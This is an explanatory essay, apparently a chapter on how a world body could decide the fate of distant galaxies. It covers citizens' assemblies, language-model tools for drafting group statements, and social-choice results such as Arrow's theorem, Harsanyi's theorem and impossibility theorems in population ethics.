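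The organisers raised $972,535 of their $1.2 million target, or about $9,800 for each member, although some of the money went to local events and art projects. In their declaration, members called for enforcement of the Paris Agreement on climate change, a human right to a healthy environment and laws against "ecocide", the large-scale destruction of nature. They presented a first version at the UN climate summit in Glasgow. The UN secretary-general praised the assembly, but Curato and colleagues found little evidence that it influenced climate policy. No government had commissioned the assembly or promised to respond, and its very broad question had led to broad answers that negotiators could not easily use.

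A second global assembly, on food and climate, ran from January to March 2026. Global Citizens' Assembly's *22 Calls to Action* reports that 105 people from 60 countries and territories met for 42 hours. The organisers again drew points on a map, but Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly* explains that they slightly favoured regions vulnerable to climate change and had each local partner find five to ten candidates. The members agreed on 22 recommendations. This assembly had closer official ties, since it supported the Brazilian presidency of the COP30 climate summit, and the organisers took the results to London Climate Action Week in June 2026. It is not yet clear whether governments will act on the recommendations.

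*Analysing the Global Assembly's influence* (Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues, 2025) argues that organisers have to design an assembly's links with other institutions as carefully as its discussions. Officials can ignore the results if those links are too weak, and can take over the assembly if they are too close. The world body could avoid both problems by promising in advance that the ballot will include every criterion the assembly lists. It could not then drop an unwelcome option, and the assembly would not have to lobby anyone. National governments and summits have rarely offered citizens such a definite role, though Citizens' Track on AI, a 2026 campaign, calls for global citizen deliberation to be at the centre of international AI governance.

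### Framing, confidence and politeness

Critics of citizens' assemblies suspect that the organisers largely determine the result. There is some evidence for this in the 2021 assembly. Its expert committee chose to focus on what could happen within five years. It talked mostly about cutting emissions and little about adapting to a warmer climate, and it set aside "degrowth", the idea that rich economies should shrink or stop growing. Curato and colleagues found the same gaps in the members' discussions. They also found no climate denial, although 32 per cent of the members had said during recruitment that climate change was not a global crisis.

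Curato and colleagues offer the committee's influence only as a likely explanation. Many members had found the recruitment question hard to answer, so some who said no may have had no firm opinion. Members also did not just repeat what the experts told them. Several blamed rich countries for living off the resources of poor ones, and the 2026 assembly rejected the idea that shoppers should bear the burden of changing the food system.

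Framing is a serious problem for an assembly that writes a ballot paper, because voters can't choose an option they never see. The best test would be to run several assemblies at once, each briefed by a different side. If briefings by preservationists and total utilitarians led to similar lists, the framing probably mattered little. If the lists differed, the body could put the criteria from both to the vote. The cost would be very small for a decision about galaxies, since ten assemblies would cost about $10 million at the 2021 assembly's prices.

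Confident speakers may also have too much influence, especially when they speak the organisers' language. Several members of the 2021 assembly felt intimidated because they spoke no English, and English speakers seemed to dominate the conversation. Some translators reduced long speeches to a single sentence. One member who understood Hindi noticed that a translator was giving opinions the speaker had not expressed. Facilitators often asked each person to answer in turn, which ensured that quiet members had a chance to speak but could make the meeting feel like a school lesson. Many members came to see the facilitators as teachers, and trusted them and the experts more than each other.

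This evidence shows that the problem exists, but not how common it is. Curato and colleagues deliberately interviewed members from disadvantaged backgrounds, who were most likely to have experienced it, months after the event. Some remedies are straightforward. People could first discuss the question with others who share their language, and the organisers could train translators and check their work.

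Politeness may be harder to fix. One member from Southeast Asia wanted to complain about a Chinese-owned coal plant on their island, but kept quiet to avoid offending a Chinese member. The assembly endorsed a law against ecocide without looking closely at how it would work or what it would cost. Everyone could support fairness to nature in general, and members rarely discussed the cases where they might have disagreed.

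However, high agreement doesn't always depend on vague wording. In 2026, the organisers of a citizens' assembly on food and climate asked members to consider who would lose from each proposal. Rich Wilson, one of the organisers, reports in Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026) that every recommendation passed with at least 85 per cent support. One was that at least three-quarters of farm subsidies should reward sustainable practices, which is specific enough for opponents to notice. Support for protecting forests while phasing down industrial animal farming rose by 29 percentage points during the assembly, including among some members from livestock-farming communities. Members may have changed their minds because the arguments were good or because the organisers chose which arguments they heard. Parallel assemblies could help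 to distinguish between these explanations.

An assembly that only has to draft the options for a ballot needs to agree only on their wording. Its members could do this well even if they disagreed completely about W and N, so they should spend their time finding out exactly where they differ instead of looking for a statement they all accept. Discussion might still help the later vote, for instance by making majority preferences less likely to form a cycle.

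### Collective dialogues and AI-written statements

An assembly of 100 people can miss views that millions hold. A *collective dialogue* includes many more people by holding the discussion in writing. Participants answer an open question and then rate a sample of one another's answers. Software estimates how they would have rated the rest.

In 2023, Konya, Schirch and colleagues used this method to write rules for AI assistants with members of the American public. Their *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* reports that the process, which had more than 1,500 participants, took two weeks and cost about $10,000. Each of the three resulting sets of rules had between 75 and 81 per cent support. The cost per person was less than a thousandth of the Global Assembly's, but participants did not get the 68 hours that the Assembly's members had to study their subject. Because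 participants write instead of speaking, interruptions and accents don't affect who has influence, but people who write easily and have a good internet connection have an advantage.

Language models can also draft the statements. In 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known example, the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. One model drafted several possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election, collected the members' written criticisms of the winning statement and produced a revised one.

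The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups' opinions moved closer together. The revised statements also incorporated criticisms from the minority, which is some evidence that such a system would not simply write down the majority's view. But a group can prefer a statement because it is clear and balanced without agreeing on what to do. For W and N, the machine might produce "People should settle other galaxies with great care", which both sides could accept while imagining opposite futures.

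Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) have since tried similar methods in a real conflict. *Using collective dialogues and AI to find common ground between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders* describes their work with about 138 people between April and July 2024. They combined collective dialogues and language models with *bridging-based ranking*, which favours statements that have support on both sides of a divide. A simple version scores each statement by its support in the less favourable group, so a statement with 70 per cent support on both sides ranks above one with 95 per cent on one side and 40 on the other. The process produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84 per cent of the participants on each side accepted.

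That is an impressive result in the middle of a war, but the participants already worked for peace, so it is weak evidence about the two populations as a whole. Bridging would also be a poor way to choose the options for a ballot. W, C and N would all score badly because each has strong opponents, and the list would fill up with statements that hardly anyone rejects. Bridging would be more useful for finding the ground rules of the vote.

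### A short list that represents every sizeable group

*Generative social choice* aims for a list that includes the rival views. Fish, Gölz and colleagues introduced it in a 2023 paper of the same name. It treats every possible statement as a candidate, including statements nobody has written yet, and looks for a small set that represents the participants' views in proportion to how many people hold them.

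If there are n people and room for k statements, each statement should represent n/k people. With 100 people and four statements, each should represent 25. A language model first looks for the statement whose lowest rating within some group of 25 people is as high as possible. The method assigns that group to the statement, sets them aside and repeats the search among the other 75, until everyone has a statement after four rounds.

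This gives some protection to any large enough group that agrees on something. Suppose 25 people would all rate some statement at least 9 out of 10. Until one of them is assigned a statement, the one they agree on remains available, so the model's next choice must also get at least 9 from each of the 25 people it represents. The first member of the group to receive a statement will therefore rate it at least 9. The others have no such guarantee and may end up with statements they like less.

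The proof assumes that the model always finds the best statement and correctly predicts what people think of it. Real models do neither perfectly, so Fish, Gölz and colleagues tested the method on opinions about how far chatbots should adapt to their users. They produced five statements, and 93 of 100 participants felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented by them. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia extended the theory to models that make limited errors and to lists with a maximum total length. They tried it on proposals for improving a city and on reviews of medicines. Neither topic put people's deepest values at stake, and it may be harder for a model to predict what a person thinks about the fate of a galaxy.

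The length of the list also determines which groups are protected. If the list for the 100 voters has only three statements, each must represent at least 33 people, so the guarantee doesn't cover N's 25 supporters. With four statements, 25 supporters are just enough. For the whole world, a view with a billion adherents would be protected only if the list had at least nine statements.

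## Combining rankings into one choice

Once the ballot lists W, C and N, the world body still has to combine a hundred rankings into one result. As before, 40 voters rank W > C > N (W first, C second, N last), 35 rank C > N > W and 25 rank N > W > C. The obvious method is to compare the options two at a time. W beats C by 65 votes to 35, C beats N by 75 to 25, and N beats W by 60 to 40, even though the first two results suggest that W should beat N.

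The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. No option here is a *Condorcet winner*, meaning one that beats every other in pairwise votes. Whoever sets the order of voting can therefore choose the result. If W faces C first and the winner then faces N, N wins. If C faces N first, W wins, and if N faces W first, C wins.

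### Several rules, different winners

A rule that always produces a winner has to break the circle somewhere.

| Rule | How it works | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The most first choices wins | W, with 40 |
| Runoff | The option with the fewest first choices drops out, then the other two face each other | W, by 65 to 35 over C |
| Simpson–Kramer | The option whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest wins | W, which loses by 20 at worst, against 30 for C and 50 for N |
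| Borda | Two points for a first place, one for a second, none for a last | C, with 110 points, against 105 for W and 85 for N |

Three of the four rules pick W, but that is a poor argument for W, because 60 of the 100 voters prefer N to W. Plurality counts only first choices, while the Borda count uses the whole ranking. An option's Borda points equal the total votes it would get across all its pairwise contests, which for C is 35 + 75 = 110.

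Now suppose N's supporters withdraw it. W then beats C by 65 to 35, so the winner changes even though N was in last place. N's presence had helped C because 75 voters rank C above N, while only 40 rank W above N. Plurality has the same weakness, since its winner, W, loses to N if C is withdrawn instead.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining rankings satisfies a set of conditions that look mild. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their now standard form. They apply to rules that take everyone's ranking, with ties allowed, and produce a collective ranking.

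- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a complete ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if every voter strictly prefers x to y, the result puts x above y.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no voter whose strict preference for any x over any y always prevails, whatever the others think.
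- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if every voter ranks x against y the same way in two sets of ballots, both results rank x against y the same way.

The theorem is that no rule for a finite group satisfies all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority rule satisfies them all when there are only two. With three options, pairwise majority voting fails social ordering because it can produce the cycle, and Borda fails independence. If six of W's 40 supporters moved C from second place to last, C would drop to 104 points and W would win with 105, even though no voter had changed which of W and C they preferred.

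The proof shows that any rule meeting the other four conditions has a dictator. A group is *decisive* if the result puts x above y whenever all its members do. By weak Pareto, the whole electorate is decisive. Any decisive group with at least two members can be split in two, as the example illustrates. Suppose the 40 voters who rank W > C > N and the 25 who rank N > W > C together form a decisive group, while the other 35 rank C > N > W. All 65 prefer W to C, so the result puts W above C. If it also puts W above N, the 40 have prevailed on that pair against everybody else. If it doesn't, N is at least level with W and therefore above C, so the 25 have prevailed on N and C against everybody else.

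A group that prevails in this way on one pair is decisive on every pair. Suppose the 40 prevail on W over N, and they rank W > N > C while all the others put N first and disagree among themselves about W and C. The result puts W above N because the 40 prevail, and N above C because everyone agrees, so it must put W above C. Only the 40 are sure to prefer W to C, and by independence the position of N cannot matter, so the 40 decide between W and C by themselves. Similar steps cover the other pairs. Repeatedly splitting the group produces smaller decisive groups until only one person is left.

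### What it costs to give up a condition

The body could allow gaps in the collective ranking. For example, it could rank x above y only when every voter does, and otherwise leave the two unranked. That rule satisfies all the other conditions, but it leaves W, C and N unranked because the voters are not unanimous about any pair, so N would win by default. The body could instead keep the ranking complete but let ties be inconsistent, so that x can tie with y and y with z while x beats z. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that this always creates an oligarchy, a group that decides the ranking when its members agree and in which each member can veto any strict preference.

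Giving up independence makes it possible to use Borda. But then anyone who can add or remove an option can change which of two others ranks higher, and voters can gain by ranking a rival last, a form of manipulation covered in a later section. Still, independence may be too strict. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argues that the case for it confuses different meanings of "irrelevant". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with the American presidential election of 2000. Whether voters as a group preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush should not depend on what they thought of Abraham Lincoln. But Ralph Nader was on the ballot, and Arrow's condition excludes information about him too. In the earlier example, N is a serious option with 25 first choices, so there is a case for counting voters' opinions of it.

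A third possibility is to have voters grade each option, for example as excellent, acceptable or terrible, and rank the options by their median grades. Removing N then cannot affect the order of W and C, since their grades stay the same. This works only if voters mean roughly the same thing by each grade. If one voter's "acceptable" might be another's "terrible", the grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and a theorem much like Arrow's applies. The economist Amartya Sen showed that numerical scores also help only if one person's scores can be compared with another's, which the next section discusses.

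### Views that fit on one line

The remaining option is to give up unrestricted domain. A rule only has to work for combinations of views that occur, and some combinations never produce cycles.

Suppose 101 voters consider only how many of the reachable galaxies people should settle. Thirty want none, 25 want one in ten and 46 want all of them, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite on either side. Such preferences are *single-peaked*. Settling one galaxy in ten beats settling none by 71 to 30 and beats settling all by 55 to 46, so it wins despite having the fewest first choices. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked along the same line, pairwise majorities never form a cycle and the median voter's favourite wins. With an even number of voters, pairwise votes can tie, but adding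 one fixed "phantom" ballot breaks the ties.

No ordering of the three options along a line makes all hundred voters single-peaked. Single-peaked voters never rank the middle option last, but 35 voters rank W last, 25 rank C last and 40 rank N last. The best ordering puts C in the middle and fits 75 of the 100 voters. Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no ordering makes the rankings in Condorcet's original paradox all single-peaked either.

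Some political theorists hope that discussion will bring people's views onto a common line, so that they agree on what the disagreement is about even if they still disagree on what to do. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested this with nine Deliberative Polls. In a Deliberative Poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing materials. The participants then spend a weekend discussing the issue in small groups and questioning experts, and answer the same questions again at the end. The nine polls covered 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas, the British monarchy and whether Australia should become a republic. Each poll had between 132 and 343 participants.

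For each issue, List and colleagues found the line that fitted the most participants. The share who fitted it rose by 10 percentage points on average. The largest rise, from 52 to 80 per cent, was on how towns around New Haven in Connecticut should share tax revenue. Agreement about the best option increased on only four of the 13 issues, so participants did not simply converge on one answer. The rise was 15 points among those who knew most at the end and 5 points among the others, which suggests that learning played a part.

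An experiment within the New Haven poll supports the view that discussion was the cause. Half the participants discussed revenue sharing first, and the other half the local airport. In both groups, the rise on revenue sharing came largely or entirely around the time they discussed it.

The results are less encouraging for a decision about the distant future. On the three issues that had already received the most public attention, the average change was slightly negative. People have argued about religion, nature and the good life for much longer than about electricity supply, so discussion may also do little to change those views. The study shows that deliberation can make views more orderly, which makes cycles less likely, but it does not show that deliberation removed a cycle, because all 13 issues already had a Condorcet winner before the discussions began.

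The question closest to a moral dispute was what goals an electricity company should pursue, such as low cost, a clean environment or power for everyone's basic needs. In the two polls that listed five goals, the best line fitted the rankings of only 36 and 33 per cent of participants after the weekend, up from 24 per cent in both. The goals seem to have differed in too many ways to be arranged along one line.

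W, C and N also differ in more than one way. A line could run from leaving the cosmos alone (N), through some settlement (C), to settling almost everything (W). The 25 voters who rank N > W > C do not fit this line, but they need not be confused. They may think that people should leave other galaxies alone, but that any settlement should at least benefit as many beings as possible instead of preserving one species' customs. Discussion might make these voters surer of their ranking, and the cycle would remain. The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in the 1970s that when options vary along two or more dimensions, there is usually no stable majority winner, and a series of majority votes can lead to almost any outcome. The body shouldn't count on deliberation to produce rankings that fit a single line.

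### Voting on the reasons separately

The body might split the decision into simpler questions and vote on each. This creates a new problem, which legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. Under the law, the defendant owes them if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Does the defendant owe damages? |
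|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant pays if the court votes on the premises, but not if it votes only on the conclusion. With three premises, each can have two-thirds support even though no judge accepts the conclusion. This happens if a third of the judges reject only the first premise, another third only the second, and the rest only the third.

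This is the basic paradox of judgment aggregation, and it extends beyond majority voting. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that when a group votes on connected propositions like these, no procedure can treat all members equally, decide every proposition by the same standard using only the votes on that proposition, and always reach complete and consistent conclusions.

If the world body voted separately on moral criteria and on facts, the results could contradict a direct vote on what to do. Suppose it agrees to settle other galaxies if, and only if, flourishing lives there would be better than untouched nature and settlers' lives would flourish. Of the 100 members, 40 accept both claims, 30 accept only the moral one and 30 accept only the factual one. Each claim passes by 70 to 30, so the body should settle the galaxies. But a direct vote on settlement fails by 60 to 40.

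Voting on the premises gives the body consistent reasons it can publish, but may commit humanity to something most members oppose. Voting on the conclusion avoids that but leaves the body unable to explain its decision. The world body has a better option because a small trial settlement could provide evidence about the factual claim, even though no experiment can test the moral one. If everyone became convinced that settlers flourish, support for settlement would rise from 40 to 70. If everyone rejected that claim, support would fall to zero. The body could therefore vote on the moral criterion now and make any settlement conditional on what it learns. This works less well if people's beliefs about the facts depend on their values, or if members disagree about what counts as flourishing.

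### Moral theories as voters

A person who is unsure whether utilitarianism or a duty-based ethics is correct faces a similar problem, because they have to combine the theories' conflicting rankings before acting. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed treating each theory as a voter whose ballot is weighted by the person's *credence* in it, meaning how likely they think it is to be true. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends the Borda count for theories that only rank options, with no measure of how much better one is than another.

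In one example, a judge believes that a murder suspect is innocent, but a crowd outside will riot if she acquits him. She can convict him, call a retrial or acquit him. She has 35 per cent credence in a utilitarian theory that ranks these options in that order. A common-sense theory, at 34 per cent, ranks a retrial first, acquittal second and conviction last. A duty-based theory, at 31 per cent, ranks acquittal first, a retrial second and conviction last. If she followed only the theory she finds most likely, she would convict a man she believes is innocent. The Borda rule instead selects a retrial, which every theory ranks first or second.

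A retrial would also win every pairwise vote, so this case doesn't show why Borda is better than a rule that always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one. For that, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that becoming more confident in a theory should never make the result worse according to that theory. Borda always meets this condition, but every such rule sometimes violates it. In one of their examples, a military commander has four options and five moral theories. When her credence in one theory rises from 1/16 to 5/20, the Simpson–Kramer rule switches from the option that this theory ranks second to the one it ranks third. The same can happen in an election, where a group of like-minded voters may get a better result by not voting.

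Another of their arguments fits Borda less well. They consider a manager with three job applicants and three moral views, whose rankings form a cycle like that of W, C and N. Each applicant appears once in each position, so they think the ranking with the most credence should decide. In their case, with credences of 40, 30 and 30 per cent, Borda agrees. When the hundred voters split 40, 35 and 25, the same reasoning favours W but Borda picks C, so we have to reject either the intuition or the rule.

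Splitting one option into two can also change what Borda recommends. In another of their cases, a runaway train will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it with a switch, killing one person, or pushes a large man into its path. With the credences they assume, Borda recommends the switch. But if the bystander can turn the switch left or right with the same effect, and these count as two options, Borda recommends doing nothing.

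The world body could change its result in the same way. To allow for ties, suppose an option's score on each ballot is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. C then leads W by 20 to 10 in total. If the ballot paper lists two versions of C that every voter ranks as tied, each version still scores 20, but W rises to 40 and wins.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord respond by giving each option a size, so that two halves of an option count for no more than the whole. This works only if there is a sensible way to assign sizes, which Tarsney (2019) doubts in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*. There may be only one way to leave every galaxy untouched and countless ways to settle them. If N therefore has almost no size, while W and C are equally large, W wins instead of C. Tarsney's alternative starts from pairwise votes and rejects an option only when some rival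 beats both it and everything it beats. In a three-way cycle no option is rejected, so W, C and N would all remain and the body would still have to choose.

In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson also objects that rules such as Borda, which avoid comparing how much is at stake for each theory, can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory involved. This matters for a body that allocates galaxies in many separate decisions. Other philosophers propose a moral parliament in which delegates representing each theory bargain, which a later section discusses.

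### When one criterion contradicts itself

Even a unanimous vote for W would not settle what to do, because "as many flourishing lives as possible" requires some way to compare a smaller, happier population with a larger, less happy one. Population ethics, the branch of philosophy that studies such comparisons, has its own impossibility theorems. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* describes several by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. The simplest uses four conditions, each of which applies when other things are equal.

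- *Quality*: at least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- *Dominance addition*: making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living does not make a population worse.
- *Inequality aversion*: take any group at a high level of welfare, together with any lower level and a level between the two. There is some larger number of people such that, if they join the group at the lower level, it would be at least as good for everyone to have the level in between.
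- *Egalitarian dominance*: if two populations are the same size, the first is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.

Each condition seems reasonable, but together they form a cycle. In the table, a welfare of 100 stands for a wonderful life and 3 for a life barely worth living. Population P is one of those that must exist if the quality condition holds.

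| Population | Who is in it |
|---|---|
| P | 10 billion people at 100 |
| Q | The same 10 billion at 101, plus a vast number at 1 |
| R | As many people as Q, all at 2 |
| S | As many people as Q, all at 3 |

By dominance addition, Q is at least as good as P. By inequality aversion, R is at least as good as Q if the added group is large enough. By egalitarian dominance, S is better than R. So S is better than P, but the quality condition requires P to be at least as good as S.

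Arrow's theorem needs voters who might disagree, whereas this contradiction can arise within one person's moral intuitions. Because the conditions contradict each other, every exact version of W must violate at least one of them. Adding up total welfare violates the quality condition, since enough lives barely worth living would be better than any given number of wonderful ones. Derek Parfit named this implication the Repugnant Conclusion.

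Maximising average welfare avoids that result but can favour adding tortured people over adding people with good lives, which may be worse. If 10 billion people each have welfare of 100, adding another 10 billion at 90 lowers the average to 95, while adding 100 million tortured people at −100 lowers it only to about 98.

Eckersley suggests leaving some populations unranked, and recommends this for AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives. He also proved that leaving one comparison open is never enough to break such a cycle. If the body left open only the comparison between P and S, the other three steps would still imply that S is better. It has to leave at least two open, such as P with S and Q with R. Leaving comparisons open reflects what many people believe more accurately than a precise formula does, but it does not determine which population to create. W's supporters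 would have to decide which condition to give up, and they could disagree about that as deeply as the whole electorate disagrees about W, C and N.

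## Combining how strongly people hold their views

The hundred voters' rankings don't show whether W's 40 supporters think C is nearly as good as W or nearly as bad as N. Suppose every voter also scores the options from 1 to 10, and everyone in a group gives the same scores.

| Number of voters | W | C | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 35 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 25 | 9 | 3 | 10 |

The scores fit the earlier rankings, but they show that N's supporters like W almost as much as N, while C's supporters barely tolerate W. W gets 660 points in total, C 625 and N 585. Totals can't form a cycle as majorities can. If N dropped out and nobody changed their other scores, W would still lead C. The economists Blackorby and Bossert regard richer information of this kind as the most promising way around Arrow's theorem.

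This escape works only if a point from one voter means as much as a point from another. If points from C's supporters counted for just 12 per cent more, C would win.

Gambles can show how one person's scores relate to each other. If a voter is indifferent between getting C for certain and tossing a coin between W and N, then C lies halfway between them on her scale. The zero and the size of a unit on that scale are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, so no gamble can show whether her units are larger than her neighbour's. Rough comparisons still seem possible in extreme cases. In Sen's example, Nero's gain from the burning of Rome seems smaller than the combined losses of all the other Romans.

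Comparing moral theories raises the same problem. Suppose a policy would halve average wellbeing but quadruple the population, so that total wellbeing doubled. Adopting the policy would be wrong according to average utilitarianism, and rejecting it would be wrong according to total utilitarianism, but which mistake is worse? *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) shows that the answer depends heavily on the population size at which the two theories are assumed to attach equal importance to changes in wellbeing. If that size is one person, total utilitarianism will determine almost every real choice about population, because the real world has billions of people. If it is 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism will determine almost every one.

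### Sum, product and minimum

Let uᵢ(x) be voter i's score, or *utility*, for option x. The economist Moulin singles out three ways to turn these scores into a collective one:

- the sum, Σᵢ uᵢ(x)
- the product, Πᵢ uᵢ(x)
- the minimum, minᵢ uᵢ(x)

The option with the highest collective score wins. With the scores above, each formula produces a different winner. The table shows the sum as an average per voter and the product as its hundredth root. Neither conversion changes the order of the options.

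| Formula | W | C | N | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6.60 | 6.25 | 5.85 | W |
| Product | 4.35 | 5.61 | 5.44 | C |
| Minimum | 1 | 3 | 4 | N |

Low scores pull the product down sharply, because raising one voter's score from 1 to 2 doubles it, just as raising another's from 5 to 10 does. W's product is therefore much lower because 35 voters give it 1. The minimum depends only on the scores of the voters who like an option least.

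The formulas also require different comparisons between people. To use the sum, the body has to compare the size of one voter's gain with another's loss, but it can ignore their starting points. If C's supporters added 9 points to all their scores, W would still win because every option would gain equally, but if they doubled their scores, C would win.

If the body multiplies scores, it doesn't have to compare units between voters, because doubling one group's scores multiplies every option's product by the same factor. But each voter's scale must have a meaningful zero. If C's supporters added 9 points to all their scores, the winner would change from C to W. Bargaining theory, which a later section covers, sets the zero at what each party would get if talks failed. If the body uses the minimum score, it must compare levels between voters. It must know that one voter's 3 is worse than another's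 4, though not how much worse.

All three belong to one family of formulas,

Σᵢ uᵢ(x)^(1−α) / (1−α),

where α sets how much priority low scores receive. When α is 0, this is the sum. As α approaches 1 it ranks options as the product does, and as α grows without limit it ranks them by the minimum. The body could therefore also choose something in between.

### An experiment on compromise

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people to choose between the sum and the product without naming either. Participants imagined advising a local health department and picked the "best compromise" from three proposals, each of which would help three equally large groups. The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, cheaper visits or longer lives. In one scenario, one proposal saved every group $51 on a medical visit, and another saved one group $1 and the other two $101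 each. The second has the larger sum, 203 against 153, but the first has a far larger product, 132,651 against 10,201.

The researchers recruited American adults through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and assigned 102 to each of four conditions. One condition showed only numbers, and the others added charts that represented the sum as an area, the product as a volume, or both. Participants in each condition gave 216 answers to scenarios in which the formulas produced different results. With numbers alone, 116 answers (54 per cent) matched the product and 37 (17 per cent) matched the sum. In the conditions with charts, between 145 and 165 answers matched the product and between 24 and 38 matched the sum. More answers matched the product than the sum even when participants saw only the chart that represented the sum.

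The charts seem to have helped people understand the task. When both formulas favoured the same proposal, people picked it in 42 per cent of answers without charts and 64 to 76 per cent with them. The sample was unusual, since only 646 of 3,239 applicants passed the initial test on reading charts.

Participants also preferred the product to the minimum, and to a sum with a penalty for inequality. But at two moderate settings of the penalty, the penalised sum led to the same choices of proposal as the product in every scenario, so the experiment can't show which formula better describes people's judgments. It does show that many people will give up some of the total for a more even result, but not whether they would do so for moral views they reject, because every group in the experiment wanted something harmless.

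The choice of formula often makes no difference. Moore and colleagues found that the sum and the product disagreed in about 17 per cent of randomly generated scenarios. In three existing data sets used in research on AI and human judgment, the figure ranged from 0.7 to 15 per cent.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi published the main argument for the sum in 1955. It uses *expected utility theory*, in which a person scores each outcome and ranks gambles by their average score, weighted by probability. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves sets out the premises for a fixed group of people who face gambles with known probabilities.

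- Each person's ranking of gambles obeys expected utility theory.
- The collective ranking of gambles obeys it too.
- If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the collective ranking. If someone also finds it better, the collective ranking puts it higher.

The theorem is that the collective ranking must then follow a weighted sum of individual scores, with a positive weight for each person.

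Under the third premise, two gambles that give everyone the same expected score must rank equally, so an option's collective score depends only on the list of individual scores. A coin toss between two outcomes gives each person the average of their two scores, and under the second premise, its collective score is the average of the two outcomes' collective scores. Averaging two lists of individual scores therefore always averages their collective scores. Only a weighted sum of the individual scores (plus a constant) has this property.

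Multiplying people's scores violates one premise or another, depending on when the body multiplies. Suppose one outcome gives Annie 9 and Bob 1, and another gives Annie 1 and Bob 9. Each outcome has a product of 9, and a fair coin toss between them gives each person an expected score of 5. If the body multiplies the expected scores, it values the toss at 25 although both possible outcomes are worth 9, which violates expected utility theory. If it multiplies the scores after the toss, it values the toss at 9 and ranks it below a guaranteed outcome that gives each person 4, with a product of 16, even though Annie and Bob would both prefer the toss.

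The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's second premise in 1967. He argued that tossing a coin for the prize may be better than handing it to Annie, because the toss gives Bob a fair chance. The premise rules this out if Annie winning and Bob winning are equally good outcomes. People who think equality matters in itself also have a reason to reject the third premise, because a gamble that everyone likes beforehand can leave some people far worse off than others.

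Sen's best-known objection is that adding up scores derived from gambles may not add up wellbeing or strength of conviction. Suppose someone prefers one galaxy for certain to an even chance of three. She may think that extra galaxies matter less and less, or she may just dislike gambling, and her scores would be the same either way. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) report that Sen considered Harsanyi's result "primarily a representation theorem", meaning that it shows how to write a ranking down but does not defend utilitarianism. Greaves replies that "wellbeing" had no precise scale before decision theory provided one, and calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) accepted that he and Sen had overlooked a feature of expected utility theory, but he did not think this was enough to vindicate Harsanyi.

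For the world body, the more serious gap is that the theorem doesn't determine the weights. A rule that gave one voter a million times as much weight as anyone else would satisfy all three premises. Nebel explains that the philosopher John Broome suggests comparing benefits to different people by judging which benefit counts for more. That may help a single person form a view about what is best overall, but it doesn't help a body whose members disagree about which benefits count for more.

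### Agreement for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's third premise looks almost undeniable when everyone accepts the same probabilities, but much less plausible when they don't. Suppose the body is considering a trial settlement in another galaxy. W's supporters give success a score of +10 and failure −10. They think success is 90 per cent likely, so their expected score is +8. N's supporters give success −10 and failure +10, because a disaster would put people off settling space. They think failure is 90 per cent likely, so their expected score is also +8.

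Both groups vote for the trial, but no single probability of success would make it benefit both. They agree only because at least one group is wrong about the facts. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont argue for deferring to people's tastes but not to their empirical beliefs. Broome also showed that when people disagree about probabilities, a collective ranking cannot both be coherent and respect every unanimous preference.

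The body could avoid this by asking voters to score outcomes instead of policies and applying one set of probabilities to everyone's scores. The probabilities might come from experts or from forecasters with good records. This method would sometimes override a unanimous vote, and it would give a lot of power to whoever chose the forecasters. But it would at least stop the body from launching a settlement that half its members support only because they expect it to fail.

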